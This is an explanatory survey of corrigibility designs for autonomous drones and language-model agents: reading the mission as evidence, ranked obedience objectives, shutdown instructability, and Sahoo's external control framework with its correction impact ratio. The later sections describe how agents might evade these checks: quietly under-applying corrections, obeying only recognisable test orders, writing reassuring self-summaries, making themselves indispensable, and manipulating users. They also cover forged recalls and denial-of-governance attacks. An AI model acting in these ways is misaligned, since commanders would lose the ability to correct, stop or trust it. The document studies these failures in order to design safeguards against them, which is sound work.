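Engineers can keep a written mission objective and change how the machine uses it. The machine could treat the objective as evidence of what the commander wants, and a recall order as further evidence. Alternatively, engineers could make the machine obey a recall order however certain it is of its objective, either by ranking obedience above the mission or by enforcing the order from outside the machine's planning.

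### Reading the mission as evidence

Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who scores a robot's routes to make it reach its target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her scoring gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the scoring literally may drive into it.

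They propose that the robot interpret the written objective in the context for which Alice wrote it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write an objective the better its results are, by her true standards, in the situations she foresaw. Alice tested the robot only where there was no lava. An objective that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests, so the robot should consider it just as compatible with what she wrote.

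In the mathematical version, an objective is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as dirt, grass or lava. After seeing the written weights w̃, the robot gives the possible true weights w the probability

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(w) is the robot's prior belief. M̃ is a model of the situations the designer foresaw. φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot would meet there if it followed the written objective, so w·φ̃ is how good that behavior would be if w were the true objective. β measures how skilled the designer is at writing objectives, and when β is zero, her choice carries no information. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective she could have written, so the fraction is the probability that she would have picked this one.

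The following case is this reference's own. Before launch, a commander scores every tracked vehicle that a drone destroys at +1. She has rehearsed the mission in a valley where all the tracked vehicles are enemy tanks. The drone then finds a tracked vehicle of a type missing from the briefing. She might value its destruction at +1, like a tank's, or at −5, because it carries wounded soldiers. No such vehicle appeared in the rehearsal, so the fraction in the formula is the same for both values, and the drone is left with its prior. If that prior is even, its options are worth:

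| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 |
| Leave the vehicle alone | 0 |
| Ask, if the commander answers correctly and asking is free | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

A drone that took the briefing literally would count the vehicle as +1 and attack.

Now suppose the rehearsal had included one vehicle of this type, and the commander had chosen between scoring all tracked vehicles and scoring only tanks. With β at 1, she would have scored all of them 73 percent of the time if she valued this one at +1, but only 0.7 percent of the time if she valued it at −5. Her choice to score all of them therefore raises the probability that she values it at +1 to 99 percent. Attacking is then worth about 0.95, and asking adds less than 0.05. Whether the system has good reason to attack or to ask under the same briefing therefore depends on which vehicles were in the rehearsal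 when she wrote it.

The same approach can help with a recall. If nobody rehearsed the mission under a ceasefire, the briefing is no evidence of what the commander would want during one, so the drone has a reason to heed an order she sends then.

### Why doubt alone doesn't make a machine careful

A robot that maximizes its average score and can't learn more about its objective acts as if it were certain of that objective, as in the Markov decision processes described earlier. If the vehicle in the example had been worth +1 or −0.5, the average would be +0.25, and a drone that couldn't ask would attack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample plausible objectives and choose the route with the highest worst-case score across them.

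"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot that treats its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. In a simulated grid called Lavaland, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, but lava made up 5 percent of the squares in the test maps. This robot crossed lava less often than one that took the objective literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and each square appeared to the robot as 50 raw numbers. Every method did worse when the robot first sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because it then sometimes mistook lava for the target.

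The version without a detector partly answers the objection that designers can't list every possible mistake. The designers didn't have to name lava, because it looked different enough to the robot's sensors. But a ceasefire may not be visible from the air, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to an objective close to the true one.

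Planning for the worst case also requires a point of comparison. If the robot compares each route with staying where it started, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. If it instead compares each route with its behavior in training, it falls back on something similar to that behavior. The second comparison worked better in Lavaland, but it could lead an armed drone to keep doing what it did in training.

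A robot can also be too cautious. If it avoids everything unfamiliar, it will avoid a pot of gold along with the lava, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea by having the machine query the designer to narrow down the true objective. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers provide more information at the start by writing a separate objective for each environment, and the machine combines these as separate pieces of evidence. A commander could likewise score the mission separately for open country, a town and a ceasefire, without having to find one formula that suits all three.

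### The cost of too much doubt

In the customer model described earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much doubt made a robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

An invented example shows why the number of options can matter. Photographs of one particular bridge are worth 10 points to a commander, and a drone has a hint that identifies the right bridge 90 percent of the time. The drone proposes one bridge, and if it's wrong, the commander rejects the proposal and the drone gets no second try. If the drone follows the hint, its proposal is worth 9 points on average. If its designers have programmed it to treat the hint as worthless, it proposes a bridge at random, which is worth an average of 5 points with two bridges but only 1 with ten.

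Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect incentives for human oversight to become harder to create as a machine's decisions become more complex. Inverse Reward Design reduces the drawbacks of uncertainty because it doesn't make a machine equally unsure about everything. The drone in the earlier example can be sure about tanks, which the commander covered in rehearsal, and unsure about the vehicle she never mentioned.

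### Can engineers build assistance-game agents at scale?

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, because the machine must track many possible goals and predict how a person will act. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that helps a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier research.

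A standard trial-and-error training method failed because the assistant was usually wrong when it placed or broke blocks early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A separate search program uses those estimates to compare possible moves.

In simulations with a model of a human builder, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of each house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 percent and saved the builder almost no work. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and a human expert 4.0.

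AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height. A commander would want the same response from a drone that had misunderstood her, but the game didn't test recall because it had no off switch. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. Overman and Bayati's experiments came closer to testing recall because the human could stop an action, but only after the AI had asked.

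The training method also depends on a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behavior. Models of near-perfect builders predicted real people poorly. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. A similar model of a commander would need examples of her recalling drones, which are presumably much rarer in wartime than misplaced blocks are in building sessions.

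In one failed repair, they tried to give the assistant a clearer signal by rewarding it only for its own correct blocks. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. A drone scored only on the targets it hits itself could have the same incentive.

### Ranking obedience above the mission

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on doubt. The machine has five objectives, with the mission last:

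| Rank | Objective | What a drone loses points for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Acting, or switching itself off, without waiting for approval |
| 2 | Access to the switch | Changing the chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Sending any false message |
| 4 | Caution | Changing what could still be achieved afterward, judged by a varied set of other goals |
| 5 | The mission | Failing to photograph the bridge |

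The machine multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the mission can make up for a loss of deference. Suppose the mission is worth between −10 and 10 points with a weight of 1, and the smallest possible caution penalty is half a point. By this reference's calculation, weights of 73, 43, 42 and 41 for the four safety objectives meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 73 = 146 points over acting. Truthfulness, caution and the mission can together add at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points in favor of acting.

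The probability that the mission is good doesn't appear in that comparison, so a drone that is certain of its mission waits just as readily as one that is unsure. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible side effects. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes, and regardless of what the human and the machine each know, so it rules out the cases Garber and colleagues found in which a machine does best by acting without asking.

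This kind of obedience also extends to people who shouldn't be in charge. The self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would have to wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi shows that a fully corrigible machine can still do harm if the human approves everything. In the example, the machine waits, receives permission and carries out an action worth −2, when being switched off would have been worth −1. The result is beneficial on average only if the human stops the machine whenever stopping is better and switching it off is not harmful in itself.

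### What happens if the machine learns the objectives imperfectly

Engineers would probably have to train a machine to estimate some of these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Failure means acting or shutting down without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact. ε_ctrl is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best possible total score, and ε_model is the largest error in its estimate of that score. C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, C is about 3, so the combined error must be about 0.003 points or less to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent. Doubling the four safety weights raises this limit to about 0.09 points, although a mistake in judging any of those objectives also counts double.

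Nayebi's abstract describes objectives learned to a small average error, but the theorem relies on a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. A drone could judge obedience almost perfectly in a million ordinary cases and badly in one strange case, the kind in which recall orders are most useful. Its average error would be tiny, but the theorem would guarantee very little.

The proof for many rounds has stricter requirements. It uses a discount factor, the weight a machine gives each round relative to the one before. Unless designers also limit the size of the rewards, this factor must be about one third or lower, so an outcome ten rounds away counts for at most about one 59,000th as much as an immediate one. With a factor of one third, the bound also multiplies the error by about 29,500 over ten rounds. The machine might still obey, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about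 a six-hour patrol unless the errors are extremely small.

An enemy might also overwrite the system's objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered machine would ever disobey. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however, so engineers could check whether a recovered drone would disobey during its next mission.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

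The two conditions on which Nayebi relies for a beneficial result come from earlier work. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define shutdown instructability, a version of corrigibility that depends on what the machine does and not on its reasons. It has three parts:

- Obedience means that the machine, along with any others it has created, shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better than continuing. The machine must not prevent this, for example by deceiving her.
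- Caution means that shutting down is never worse on average than a neutral outcome.

Their proof that such a machine benefits people is short. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human orders a stop and the machine obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the result is on average at least as good as always stopping, which caution ensures is acceptable.

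Caution is needed as well as obedience, because a system that obeys every order to stop can still make itself indispensable. For example, a drone could guide a convoy halfway through a minefield, after which no sensible commander would recall it. Switching off can also be dangerous, as Carey and Everitt note for a system that runs an electricity network. A drone carrying a live warhead over a town likewise needs a safer response to "stop" than cutting its engine.

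The machine could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a machine "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever stopping is better, with or without an order. Such a machine needs less supervision, which would suit a drone out of contact. But in one of their examples, a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what he requests still counts as shutdown aligned, because it has correctly worked out what he values.

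The difference shows when people change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that a system's obedience and a human's vigilance are together equivalent to the system never obstructing her, as long as changing her mind doesn't make her less vigilant. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee this. A commander who has just agreed to a ceasefire needs a machine that responds to her new wishes, even if it had learned her old ones well.

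Carey and Everitt find that several earlier methods, including assistance games and utility indifference, achieve this only under strong assumptions. Utility indifference compensates a machine for being shut down so that it has no preference either way. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm lets a machine maximize any objective, including a fixed mission, as long as the machine meets the three conditions. But two of those conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on what the human truly values. If engineers could write that down, they could make it the machine's objective and would have much less need for a recall order. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the commander, or penalties for effects that are hard to reverse.

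### Restrictions the machine can't reason its way around

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a framework for military agents built on large language models. These agents take instructions in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools. Sahoo worries less about open refusal than about an agent that accepts a correction and then adjusts its plan so that little changes. To detect this, the framework uses a correction impact ratio:

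CIR = actual change in behavior / intended change in behavior

A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means the agent carried on almost as before. Before deployment, agents would have to score at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones. Operators would also send small, harmless corrections during a mission to check that the agent still responds. These must look like routine orders, because an agent that recognized them as tests could obey them and still ignore real corrections.

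The ratio is one of six measures. The others cover whether the agent interprets orders as intended, how far its beliefs differ from the operator's, how much irreversible action it has taken, how recently the two sides synchronized, and how many members of a swarm still respond properly. The overall control score is the lowest of the six. As it falls, the agent loses freedom:

| Control score | What the agent may do |
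|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue under closer monitoring |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself and hold position, with approval for anything else |
| Below 0.2 | Return to base, hold position or power down, as planned in advance |

Software outside the agent's planning enforces these limits by removing the agent's access to tools. A commander also sets a budget for irreversible actions. Each action uses up between 0 and 1 of the budget, and when the budget runs out, the agent has to stop and get fresh approval. This could catch a series of small steps that are harmless separately but together commit the force to an attack.

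Sahoo uses an invented mission, in which eight drones watch a river crossing, to show how the parts of the framework are meant to fit together. In minute 23, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target. Five minutes later, the commander tells them to ignore the target, but one drone makes only 40 percent of the intended change. The control score falls to 0.58, and the drones may take only reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the formation returns to normal by minute 45. These numbers don't come from a field test or a simulation of real software.

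They also reveal a weakness. The disobedient drone's ratio of 0.4 counts as 0.67 on the control scale, because Sahoo divides it by the 0.6 target for moderate corrections. That score alone would have led only to closer monitoring. The restriction took effect because the drones' beliefs had drifted too far from the commander's, giving a score of 0.58. A drone that shared her beliefs but carried out only 40 percent of her order could have kept its freedom to take irreversible actions.

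An agent might also influence the measurements. The operator confirms that the two sides agree by reading summaries that Sahoo's agents write themselves, and a mission-serving agent could gain by writing reassuring summaries. Carey's hard-coded override has a similar limit, since it works only if the machine can't avoid the situation that triggers it.

### Forged recalls, lost links and the chain of command

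The four designs need different things from the people who prepare a mission, and they fail differently when an enemy interferes:

| Design | What the mission package must contain | Response to a forged recall | Response to a lost link | Whose order counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission as evidence | The objective, the situations its author foresaw, and a prior over what else she might want | Weighs it, and may doubt a real recall for the same reason | Avoids unfamiliar actions if it plans for the worst case | The person whose wishes it infers, usually the author |
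| Ranked objectives | Five scores, their weights, and a model of the off switch | Obeys if it arrives as the human's answer | Probably keeps waiting | Whoever answers or holds the switch |
| Shutdown instructability | A safe way to stop at every stage | Stopping causes no harm on average, but the mission is lost | Can't guarantee obedience while it continues | The particular human in the model |
| Sahoo's framework | Tested meanings for orders, a budget, checkpoint times, and a safe state | Defers if it passes as the operator's | Takes reversible actions, then enters a safe state | The operator, unless a higher authority finds that the operator is compromised |

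Except for the fallback and budget in the last row, these entries partly extend models that don't discuss radio links or forged orders. Armed forces would still need authentication with any of the designs. It matters most where the machine obeys without weighing the order, because a forged recall that passes the check will always work. Caution then limits the damage, because if stopping is safe at every stage, a forged recall can end the mission but can't make the drone dangerous.

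Nayebi's ranking deals well with a drone that tries to escape its operators. Flying behind a mountain would make the off switch less likely to work, so the drone would lose points on the second objective. If an enemy has already jammed the link, the drone loses no points because it didn't cause the problem. But the second objective penalizes any change in access to the switch, including an improvement. Nayebi explains in the February 2026 workshop version of the paper that the aim is to preserve access, not to maximize it. A drone that climbed above a ridge to regain contact could therefore lose points for helping its commander reach it. This conflicts with Soares and colleagues' requirement that a corrigible machine tend to repair its safety measures.

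A system that waits for approval also counts as fully deferential even if nobody answers. A jammed drone that needed approval for every step would presumably stay where it was until its fuel ran low. Designers could approve a route or a set of actions before launch, but the theorem would then apply only to the remaining decisions.

Sahoo's framework handles silence more gradually. An agent that misses a checkpoint may take only reversible actions until it synchronizes again. Meanwhile, the measure of how recently it synchronized keeps falling. If the designers set a 60-minute limit, this measure would drop below 0.4 after 36 minutes and below 0.2 after 48, which would send the drone to its safe state. The software that enforces this has to be on board because nobody can restrict the drone's tools by radio during jamming.

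An enemy could also exploit this by deliberately lowering the control score so that the framework restricts healthy drones, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance." False data could make an agent's beliefs appear to drift, and a fake report that a sensor is compromised could make the operator erase accurate information. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random, but a patient jammer wouldn't need to know them.

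The chain of command causes a different problem when a machine treats its mission as evidence of what its principal wants. Suppose a captain writes the briefing and headquarters sends the recall. The recall is direct evidence of what headquarters wants, but only indirect evidence of what the captain wants. A machine built to infer the captain's wishes could conclude that he would disagree with the recall. Its designers would have to build in the assumption that he wants to obey headquarters, or define the machine's principal as the chain of command.

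### Do these designs apply to language models?

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and an agent built on one uses that text to plan and operate tools. Such an agent has no explicit utility function, so engineers can't look up its value of U or its probability that the commander wants a mission stopped. Calculating Δ can suggest what a well-informed assistant ought to do, but it doesn't predict what a particular language model will do when it receives a recall.

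Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Inverse Reward Design to the way people infer from "some of the apples are red" that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. A language model may likewise interpret an order in light of its context without calculating a posterior. That could help it understand a short statement of commander's intent, but its interpretation is hard to check. Sahoo's answer is a test in which officers write down what each order means, testers place the order among misleading reports, and evaluators compare the agent's interpretation with the intended one.

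Training could make a language model's doubt more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this makes a model less likely to ask clarifying questions, because raters usually judge one response at a time, and that it can reward a model for misleading them. They propose training on whole conversations in which the model isn't told the user's task at the start. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the task was completed. They left this for future work, and their own experiments didn't include language models.

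Nayebi became more cautious about language models between versions. The 2025 paper called the five objectives "implementable" and suggested a measurement for each, such as the probability a model assigns to a stop token for deference and a factual accuracy test for truthfulness. The 2026 version says the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves practical methods of learning the objectives to future work. The later description seems better, because the theorems assume a machine that comes close to maximizing a known weighted sum, and training a model on five scores doesn't ensure that it pursues them in every situation.

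Shutdown instructability fits language models better, because it makes no assumption about how a machine reaches its decisions. Testers can send a stop order and see whether the agent and everything it has started stop. Carey and Everitt point out that the result applies only to a particular human and interaction, so a test with an attentive officer in a quiet room doesn't show what would happen with a tired officer under fire.

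Sahoo's external restrictions also work without access to the agent's reasoning. If an agent can release a weapon only through software that checks for a valid authorization, engineers can withdraw the authorization whether or not the agent understands or accepts the recall. They still have to make sure the order reaches that software and that the agent has no other way to fire.
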